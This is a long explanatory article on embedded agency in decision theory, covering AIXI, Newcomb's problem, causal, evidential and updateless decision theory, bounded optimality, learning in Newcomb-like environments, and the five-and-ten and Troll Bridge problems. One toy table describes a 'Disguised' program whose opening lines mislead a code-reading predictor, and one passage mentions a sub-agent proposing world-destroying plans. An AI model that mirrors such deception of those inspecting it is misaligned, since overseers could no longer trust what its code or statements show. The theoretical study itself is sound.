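# Embedded agency and the limits of an agent's control over its own source code

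## Agents that are part of the world they act in

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. Most of its standard models place the agent outside the world. The agent receives information through one channel and acts through another, and nothing else passes between it and the world. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the environment they act on, such as robots, people and programs running on a server. Other parts of the world can predict these agents, damage them or alter the program that produces their decisions, so they have only limited control, even over themselves.

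### The basic terms

Each morning, a garden robot's camera shows either a grey sky or a clear one, and the robot then either waters the vegetable bed or waits. The robot is the agent, and the garden and the weather are its environment. The camera picture is an observation, and watering and waiting are actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations the agent might have. If the robot looks only at today's sky, it has four possible policies: always water, always wait, water only under a clear sky, or water only under a grey one. The robot's source code is the program, or more broadly the physical implementation, that produces the policy.

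To compare policies we need numbers for how good each result is. These numbers are utilities:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 8 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

We also need a prior, meaning the robot's beliefs before it looks at the sky. Suppose it expects rain on half of all days, and expects a grey morning on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. A grey sky then raises the probability of rain to 80%. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under a grey sky, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and watering has 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, so the robot should wait. Under a clear sky, watering has an expected utility of 7.2 and waiting has 2, so the robot should water.

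The robot could also choose its whole policy the night before, using only its prior. Watering only under a clear sky then scores 7.6, always watering 6, always waiting 5, and watering only under a grey sky 3.4. Both procedures lead to the same behaviour because the garden responds only to what the robot does, not to what it would have done under a different sky. If something in the environment responds to the policy itself, the two procedures can lead to different behaviour.

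### Alexei and Emmy

Writers usually explain the contrast with two characters from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. He also doesn't need to think about himself, since nothing in the game can affect him.

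Alexei can try an input and observe the output. Emmy has no separate function to give inputs to, because she is part of the world she is trying to improve, and any experiment she runs is one part of that world acting on another. Her action is also a fact about her environment, and only one of her possible actions ever happens, so it is unclear what she compares when she judges that action better than the others.

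Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The calculation for the garden robot was also dualistic, because it treated the robot only as a source of actions. A real robot is in the garden, where its owner can read its program and a visitor can change it, and another robot of the same model may be next door.

### AIXI and its boundary

The best-developed theory of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It describes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating what it perceives, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops those that conflict with its experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later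 step. In symbols:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\;\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here *a* is an action, *e* is a percept (an observation together with a reward *r*), *k* is the current step, and *m* is the last step. The term ξ is the weight AIXI gives to a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions. Each program that would output those percepts when given those actions adds 2^(−*n*) to this weight, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter adds 1,024 times as much.

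The double bar marks the boundary between agent and world. Every candidate program receives the actions to its right as input and predicts only percepts. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that AIXI takes its environment to be a machine with which it can only exchange messages. No program on AIXI's list describes a world that edits AIXI. No program on the list could even contain AIXI, because the list holds only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable.

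The row of maximisations also values today's action on the assumption that AIXI will pick all of its later actions itself, and pick them well. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the original agent as one whose policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. The formula cannot represent an event that would replace that policy.

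An obvious fix is to remove the double bar and let each candidate program generate actions and percepts together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter built this version and found that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never learns to predict reliably what comes next. Those sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make prediction fail, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. If its beliefs are rescaled, the agent does learn to predict any deterministic environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agents with beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. These agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for a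 suitable class of universes, such agents can form consistent predictions of one another. A theory therefore doesn't need the boundary, at least for agents with unlimited computing power.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for actual AI systems. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026), Wyeth argued that embedded-agency objections to AIXI may be less relevant to AI as it is now developing, partly because AI systems contribute to their own improvement more by speeding up software engineering than by rewriting themselves. This is a fair point about self-rewriting, but it does not address the problems that arise when others can predict an agent or interfere with it. Supporters of AIXI also regard the theory as unfinished. In *Announcing AIXI Labs* (July 2026), the founders of a safety laboratory built around the model list as an open question how best to model embedded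 agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

### Four complications of being embedded

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an embedded agent differs from a dualistic one. They warn that these differences are entangled. Some matter more than others for an agent's control over its own source code.

An embedded agent has no clearly defined input and output channels. The garden robot affects its surroundings by watering, but also by having a program that someone can inspect. If the robot next door runs the same program and sees the same sky, it will do the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent in this position should reason as if it were controlling both robots. The answer depends on what counts as part of the agent, which physics does not settle. These effects of the agent's nature, which do not pass through its chosen action, directly limit its control.

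An embedded agent is also smaller than the world. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a full list of possible environments and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete description of her world, because that description would have to include a complete description of Emmy herself. More memory would not remove every difficulty of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road while the construction crew, who will see the map, intend to build whatever route proves it wrong. No map can then be accurate, however large it is. Being small mainly limits what an agent can know, but it also limits control indirectly, because an agent cannot prepare a good response to a situation it has never conceived of. Wyeth points out that some problems of embedded agents have little to do with computing limits. An environment that corrupts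 an agent's source code would threaten even an agent with unlimited computing power.

An agent that can reason about and improve itself gains control in one respect and loses it in another. A robot that can edit its program can change how it will behave next year, which Alexei never could, but it may not understand the result. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy can be sure that her changes will help and leave her goals unchanged. If her successor is much more intelligent than she is, Emmy has all the power while she is designing it but very little once it is running. A separate problem is that an agent that knows its own program may be able to predict what it will do, and then has to make sense of the idea of doing something else.

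Finally, an embedded agent is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world. Its parts can break or work against each other, and outsiders can replace them. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that would make money by destroying the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists the dangers from outside as spying, manipulation and damage. Being made of parts is the most serious of the four complications for control because it exposes the machinery the agent uses to make its choices.

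### Two theories of choice and Newcomb's problem

Philosophers studied part of this subject long before anyone spoke of embedded agents. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor, often called Omega, studies the agent and predicts the choice. Omega puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

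Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by their expected causal effects. When the agent chooses, the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and the agent can't change that. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking only the opaque box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every value of *p*, so CDT recommends taking both. The standard objection is that agents who follow this advice nearly always find the opaque box empty. Defenders of CDT reply that Omega has arranged to reward irrational people, and that once the boxes are filled, an agent who leaves one behind only loses $1,000.

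Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, and with these sums would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theorists object that an agent who follows this advice is acting to get good news about something it can no longer influence.

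Copies of an agent raise the same issue as Omega, but without any special powers of prediction. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the two garden robots share a water tank, and each can take a fair share or more. CDT treats the other robot's choice as fixed and recommends taking more. EDT treats a robot's own choice as evidence of what its twin will do and recommends taking the fair share. Meulemans and colleagues regard EDT's reasoning as the natural one for embedded agents, because similarities between agents are real features of the world that a good predictor should use. This is a strong argument about prediction, but CDT and EDT disagree about whether a predictable correlation is also a reason to act.

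Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior. *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. The agent keeps to that policy after learning which case it is in, even if a different action would be better according to its current beliefs.

### What an agent might fail to control

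All of these theories assume that the agent can do what they recommend. For an embedded agent, that is at least four separate assumptions.

The agent may fail to control its present action. For example, the robot selects "wait", but a wiring fault opens the valve and waters the bed anyway. Decision theory usually sets such cases aside, which Wyeth justifies on the grounds that the theory is meant to identify the action an agent would want if it had control. But an agent that is often not in control still needs to account for this when it decides where to go and what to attempt.

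An embedded agent may fail to control its later actions. Suppose a robot decides tonight that it will wait tomorrow. The plan will work only if tomorrow's robot carries it out, and by then someone may have altered the robot, or it may judge the matter differently. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth notes that simple extensions of decision theory to a series of choices assume full control over the later ones, and so ignore the chance that the agent will be poisoned or short of sleep by then. His essay *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* treats an agent's lack of full trust in its future selves as a core problem of being embedded, which a theory should not assume away.

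An agent may not control how others read its policy. Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, fills the boxes according to what it expects the agent to do, and the agent can't decide when Omega looks or how well Omega understands what it finds. A predictor can gain further influence by announcing its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent would act as predicted under several different announcements, the predictor can choose the behaviour it wants by choosing which prediction to announce. The agent also has some influence, because the way it would respond to each announcement determines which ones can come true.

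An embedded agent may not control its own code. A robot's owner can edit its program, an accident can corrupt it, and the robot may be unable to edit it itself. An agent can control its actions without being able to edit its code, as people do when they choose what to do without any fine-grained ability to rewrite their brains. Being able to edit its code also does not give an agent control over everything else. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem can reprogram itself in front of the boxes. It can make certain that it will take only the opaque box, but it cannot control whether the million is inside, because Omega examined the old program yesterday and has already decided.

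## Choosing an action, a policy or a program

How much a choice can achieve depends on what the agent chooses and when. An agent that reprograms itself in front of Omega's boxes may choose a good program, but too late to affect what is in them. Cole Wyeth sorts theories of rational choice into three levels by what they rank. An action theory ranks actions, a policy theory ranks policies, and an agent theory ranks whole agents, meaning the programs or machines that produce policies.

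### What each theory ranks

In an action theory, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, and the agent chooses each action at the moment of acting. CDT is an action theory, as is most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

In a policy theory, the environment can also respond to what the agent would do in other situations, or to how likely the agent is to take each action. Wyeth gives the example of a person who can tell whether their spouse would be unfaithful. An agent can choose its own policy if it can settle in advance how it will act. Otherwise, a designer can choose one for it. UDT and some versions of EDT are policy theories.

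In an agent theory, the environment can respond to anything about the agent's physical make-up, including the text of its program, the memory it uses and the time it takes to reach an answer. A designer makes the choice before the agent exists.

A program determines a policy, but many programs can produce the same policy. A policy theory is therefore reliable only where any two programs with the same policy would do equally well. An action theory needs the stronger assumption that any two policies leading to the same actions would do equally well.

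Wyeth regards the levels as degrees of simplification. Action theories simplify the most and have produced nearly all the practical results, while Wyeth knows of no practical application of a policy theory. Agent theories simplify the least, but they are of little use to people, who can't redesign their own brains. In Wyeth's view, much of the debate over CDT and EDT comes from comparing theories at different levels. Abram Demski, however, denies that action and policy theories are merely answers to different questions.

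### One Newcomb problem at three levels

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of Newcomb's problem with small payoffs. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The agent may choose at random, and *q* is its probability of taking only the opaque box. Omega knows *q* but cannot foresee the result of the random draw, and it fills the opaque box with probability *q*.

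An action theory takes *q* as given. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 10*q* on average, and taking both is worth 10*q* + 5, so the theory recommends taking both, as CDT did with the larger sums.

A policy theory compares different values of *q*. The average payoff of a policy is

$$q\cdot 10q+(1-q)(10q+5)=5+5q$$

This is highest when *q* is 1. Always taking only the opaque box is worth 10, and always taking both is worth 5. Both theories use the same payoffs but give different answers, because an action theory holds Omega's prediction fixed while it varies the action, whereas a policy theory lets the prediction change with the policy.

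An action theory can sometimes reach the same answer. Suppose Omega predicts by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or real. If it is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes Omega to put 10 in the real box. If it is real, taking both boxes gains 5. With an even chance of each, taking only the opaque box adds 5 on average and taking both adds 2.5, so CDT also recommends taking only the opaque box. This requires the simulated agent to care about what the real one wins. Wyeth gives this argument as a personal reason for taking one box, and adds that it would no longer apply if Omega read the agent's neurons instead.

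Reading of that sort takes the problem to the level of programs. Suppose Omega never runs the agent's code, but looks at its opening lines and guesses the rest. Three programs might then do as follows:

| Program | What it does | Value in a policy theory | What it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | States that it will take only the opaque box, and does so | 10 | 10 |
| Thorough | Begins with the case for taking both boxes, rejects it, and takes only the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
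| Disguised | Opens with the same lines as Direct, then takes both boxes | 5 | 15 |

Direct and Thorough have the same policy but win different amounts, so no single value for that policy can be right for both. The policy theory also ranks the programs in the wrong order, since it places Disguised last. To rank them correctly, a designer would have to know how Omega reads code. This problem would disappear if Omega always worked out the true policy, but Wyeth finds it far-fetched that an environment could see an agent's policy but not its program.

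Adding more detail to a policy theory does not help. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a general model in which parts of the environment, called dependants, have policies that depend on the agent's own. A function maps the agent's policy to each dependant's policy, and if it leaves the policy unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. The model covers twins and many kinds of predictor. But the function takes only a policy as input, so it must give the same result for Direct as for Thorough.

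### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had a different reason for ranking programs, which was that thinking takes time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) begins with the perfectly rational agent, which takes the best action at every instant given its information. Such an agent can't exist in any but very simple environments, because it would need time to work out the best action. An agent that reaches the right answer eventually may still be useless, as in the paper's example of a chess program that finds the correct move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead work out which calculations are worth doing, but this also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

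Their solution is to stop asking for the best action or the best calculation and to look for the best program, since "it is over programs that designers have control". They distinguish the machine, the program it runs, and the behaviour that results. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the environments it is likely to face. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), restate the definition as a formula:

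$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_{q}p(q)\,u(h(\pi,q))$$

Here Π^*M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, *q* is now an environment and *p*(*q*) its probability, *h* is the history that results when the program runs in that environment, and *u* is the utility of that history. At each step the program runs for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If it has not produced an action by then, the machine takes a default action.

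Choosing programs can change what is rational in a game. When two players with unlimited computing power play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman for the case where the players are simple machines. If the number of internal states in each machine is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate.

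Under bounded optimality, the designer has complete control over the code, within the limits of the machine. Nothing in the environment reads or changes the program. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action, so the program affects the environment only by determining what the agent does and how quickly. A designer who expected to meet the Omega that skims the opening lines of an agent's code would need a broader definition.

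### An environment that computes the agent

Orseau and Ring object that an agent defined in this way is immortal, because it is separate from the world, which therefore cannot destroy it. They bring the agent into the world in two stages. First, they store its program and memory in the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually run, which may be different. An outside computer with unlimited power still does the agent's thinking at this stage. Second, they remove that computer, so the environment carries out the agent's computations. The environment then limits how fast the agent can think, and the agent may be able to improve its hardware.

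The best agent of this kind is the one that solves

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The initial program π₁ can be at most *l̃* bits long, a limit that represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write. ρ is the probability that the environment will produce the agent's next state given its past states, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γ is the weight given to each moment.

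This formula maximises only once, over the initial program, whereas AIXI's maximises at every step. The rest of the formula averages over what the environment does with that program. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that set the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. The agent's later choices are computations that the environment performs on the bits it received. The programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the world's starting conditions.

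Deliberation can still be useful despite that conclusion, as one of their examples shows. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. In the example, an agent is a square of cells that scores 1 for every step in which its "heart", a certain pattern inside it, survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The designer sets the square only once, but the best square may be one that learns about its surroundings and reacts to them in sophisticated ways. Over time the agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and its surroundings may disappear.

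An environment that contains the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. A designer needs to know something about the actual world, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ours to solve their equation.

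This is Wyeth's main objection to agent theories in general. The best program for the Game of Life would probably look nothing like the best program for our universe, and if the world is about to flood, the best thing to build may be a boat. Wyeth also observes that the framework has inspired no algorithms. Its basic idea is still in use, however. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an embedded agent as a simple machine simulated inside its environment. The environment can run any algorithm, and any finite computation fits into a limited region of it.

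### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

Designers who cannot calculate the best program usually write one that learns a policy by trial and error. Bell and colleagues studied what happens when the environment responds to that policy. In their example, a self-driving car alternates at random between careful and aggressive days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving turns out better. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they are careful, drivers start to cut them off. The experiment measured only the effect of a careful action, not how other drivers would respond to a careful policy.

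In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let both depend on the policy as well, and call the result a Newcomb-like decision process. Their learners are value-based, meaning they estimate the future reward from each action in each state, update the estimates with experience, and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. The designer has chosen a program that estimates the value of actions, even though the rewards also depend on the policy.

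Such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if it settles on a policy. If that policy sometimes took an inferior action, the learner would come to rate that action below another and would move away from the policy.

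In the Newcomb problem with payoffs of 5 and 10, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that keeps exploring will keep finding that the second box adds 5, so it cannot settle on the policy worth 10. If it stops exploring, it may keep taking only the opaque box, because it never learns what taking both would yield. The result changes if Omega foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in secret. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, in which value-based learners can find the best policy.

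A ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the agent. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for occasional random trials never tosses a fair coin, so it never settles on a policy.

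Learners that take higher-rated actions more often, but not always, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy in this variant is to go to Aleppo two times in three, and the simulated learners reliably found it if their randomness fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed another problem, with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and learning pushes the agent away from that mixture whenever it comes close. They proved that these learners almost surely never settle there. They suspect the same is true of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as many points as a win adds. Simulated learners kept switching from one favourite action to another, but there is no proof that this continues for ever.

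The obvious remedy is a program that evaluates policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built one in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), using infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent records their value so that its later judgements agree with its earlier ones. It finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. So far the method covers only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, which are much simpler than the self-driving car's.

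### What an agent's options are

All these theories start from a list of available actions. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that philosophers have written little about what determines which actions belong on that list. The question matters for an embedded agent because its body, like any other part of the world, can fail.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) describes a robot that can send its motors a command to move left. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to something preventing the movement, such as a slippery floor or a glass wall. Suppose that moving left has a utility of 10, a failed attempt has a utility of −50 because of the damage, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If "I move left" is one of the robot's options, its expected utility is 10, because the calculation covers only cases where the attempt succeeds and so ignores the risk of failure. Sending the command has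 an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the robot should do nothing.

One response is that options are decisions. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, imagines a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She can cross it but seriously doubts it, and it would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. Hedden requires that an agent be able to take each of its options and believe that it can, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. A twin of Jane's who shares her beliefs but is too weak to cross should get the same advice. Hedden argues that only decisions meet all three requirements. The agent must also be able to make the decision now, so a sequence of actions stretching into the future is never an option.

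Schwarz thinks this is nearly right, but doubts that agents know their own decisions well enough. An expert marksman adjusting his aim to the wind in effect chooses among thousands of slightly different joint positions, but he could not describe his choice precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had suggested treating each option as a gamble, such as "move left with probability 0.8, stay put with probability 0.2". Schwarz accepts that choices are like this, but asks how the robot could know the probabilities, which change as soon as it learns that the floor is wet.

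Schwarz's own answer is to give the agent a special set of propositions to choose from. Each is a label for one of the internal states that control the agent's behaviour, such as a motor command, but does not describe that state or anything else in the world. A robot learns from experience that it usually moves left when it chooses label X, but often doesn't on wet floors. When it chooses X, it becomes certain of X but not of where its body will go. Jeffrey's probabilities then come from what the robot has learned about each label.

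Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that an agent's options depend on the outside world as well as the agent's mind. For any agent, there could be an exact mental duplicate who is about to be hit by an unseen bus. The duplicate has no time to do or decide anything, and so has no options. If agents with identical minds always had identical options, nobody would ever have any. Koon also concludes that bodily movements can be options. On this view, an option specifies what every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over the next short interval, and the agent must in fact be able to do it.

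The argument about duplicates is a strong objection to Hedden, since making a decision takes time and outside events can interrupt it. It is less useful for the robot, which has to choose without knowing whether its motors work. Koon accepts that agents will sometimes be wrong about their options, and mentions the related difficulty of a person who can walk a tightrope across a canyon but isn't certain of it. Schwarz's labels handle this kind of uncertainty better, because they let the agent include the chance of failure in its calculation.

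They do not handle doubts about the decision itself. Suppose the robot thinks a saboteur may be watching its circuits, ready to destroy it just before it can decide to go left. If the robot decides to go left, there was no saboteur, so the calculation gives the threat no weight, just as it ignored the slippery floor when the option was moving left. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, holds that options are usually decisions the agent is certain it can make. For cases where the agent has doubts, Mullen adds conditional statements about what would happen. Schwarz instead limits decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, and concedes that this may exclude an agent that merely suspects interference.

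## How an agent can choose when its code already fixes its action

To compare its options, an agent has to work out what would follow from each, including those it will not take. This raises a logical problem for a deterministic program, which always returns the same output for the same input. Suppose the garden robot's program returns "wait" when the sky is grey. The statement "this program returns 'water' under a grey sky" is then false in the same way that "7 + 5 = 13" is false. To evaluate watering, the robot has to work out what would happen if that statement were true.

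### One program, one output

Supposing that a program returns something other than its actual output leads to a contradiction, because anyone in the imagined world could run the program and get the actual output. Researchers call this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual. Most suppositions don't have this problem. For example, if it rained last night, we can still describe a dry night without contradicting ourselves.

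This puzzle is separate from the similar problem of free will, which is about whether agents whose choices have earlier causes are free, and whether they deserve praise or blame. Someone could decide that the robot is free and still have no way to calculate what it would gain by watering. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat this as a gap in the definition of a good decision. The definition needs a rule for constructing a hypothetical situation in which a deterministic part of the world acts differently from how it actually does, and they know of no satisfactory rule.

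Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the difficulty arises only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs. Someone who wonders "what if my way of deciding had favoured the other box?" may be imagining having a different way of deciding, which is possible. People rarely know their own decision procedure well enough to rule this out, but an artificial agent that can read its source code might.

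### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and also the program of its environment, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent these instructions:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*".
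2. If you find a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

Part of the reason is how formal logic treats "if". The sentence "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent does not take the ten, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" are both true.

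Let *S* be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The agent can reason about *S* as follows:

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof.
2. The agent will then find a proof that favours the five, and will take the five.
3. The environment pays $5, so the first half of *S* is true. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if *S* has a proof, *S* is true.

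So far this shows only what would happen if *S* had a proof. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, supplies the rest. In plain words, if a system of proof can show that a sentence would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove that sentence outright. With □ for "has a proof", this is

$$\Box(\Box S\rightarrow S)\rightarrow\Box S$$

The agent's own system can carry out the four steps above, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *S*. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

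By Löb's theorem, a reliable system can endorse its own proofs in advance only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because we might expect it to be able to endorse all of them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that this is also an obstacle for logical agents that need to prove that their successors will act well. The theorem is more helpful in *Math for AI safety* (2026), where it shows that two programs will both cooperate if they read each other's source code and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will.

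Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of *S* spurious, although it contains no mistake. "If I take the ten, I get $0" is true because the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five because it has proved that sentence. Neither more thought nor experience will help, since the agent already believes only true things and never finds out what it would have got by taking the ten.

These instructions favour the five in one respect, because the agent takes it only if it finds a proof, while the ten is the default. An agent could instead look for a proof about each bill separately and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that this agent can make the same error if it knows enough about the order in which it searches for proofs. It has to know, for instance, that it would find a proof that the ten yields $0 before any proof that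 the ten yields $10. Looking at short proofs first helps in a simple environment, where the genuine proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a more complicated environment with the same payoffs lengthens the genuine proofs much more than the spurious ones.

People don't get stuck like this. Someone who is sure to take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that they would have to have gone blind, but this does no harm because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent gets stuck because its absurd belief is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that we can't yet say what people are doing right, even when every fact is known and the only task is to pick the larger sum. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will turn down $10 bills.

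### Acting against one's own predictions

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the early work on UDT, proposed a patch that researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before it compares payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action, which makes the proved sentence false. A sound proof system proves only true sentences, so an agent with such a system never finds such a proof. The rule therefore never triggers, but it still blocks spurious proofs that depend on first proving "I will not take the ten".

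Benson-Tilsen investigated whether anything else would work. His agents go through the possible payoffs of each action in a known order and record the first one they can prove. An agent that first checks whether the five is worth $5 and the ten is worth $0 takes the five, but one that first checks whether each bill is worth the highest possible amount takes the ten. Checking the highest amount first has the same effect as playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove that this action pays the maximum, and it would then take that action, contradicting the proof. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best result for every set of payoffs. The theorem applies to idealised agents that can always tell whether a sentence has a proof, which no real computer can do.

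The rule works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own behaviour, which Benson-Tilsen likens to sabotage. Nobody has shown that an agent free to edit its program would keep the rule. An agent that reasons with probabilities could use a version of the rule by taking any action to which it gives probability zero, but in one framework this may raise the probability only to an infinitely small number.

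*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* adds that an agent may know facts correlated with its action, such as what it imagines before choosing. These facts can contradict the supposition that it takes the ten, even if it has proved nothing directly about the action. An agent that drew every available conclusion would use these facts to prove something about its action, and the rule would then apply, so the objection seems most serious for agents with limited time to think.

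Demski presents a harder case in *Troll Bridge*, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if all goes well, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. The agent is certain of everything it can prove. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, and if it gives staying a probability of zero, it stays. This is called playing chicken. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays if there is a tie. A troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as playing chicken.

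Crossing is safe if the agent does it because it looks worthwhile. But suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses anyway. It was certain of the −10, so it can't have crossed to maximize expected utility. It must have been playing chicken, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

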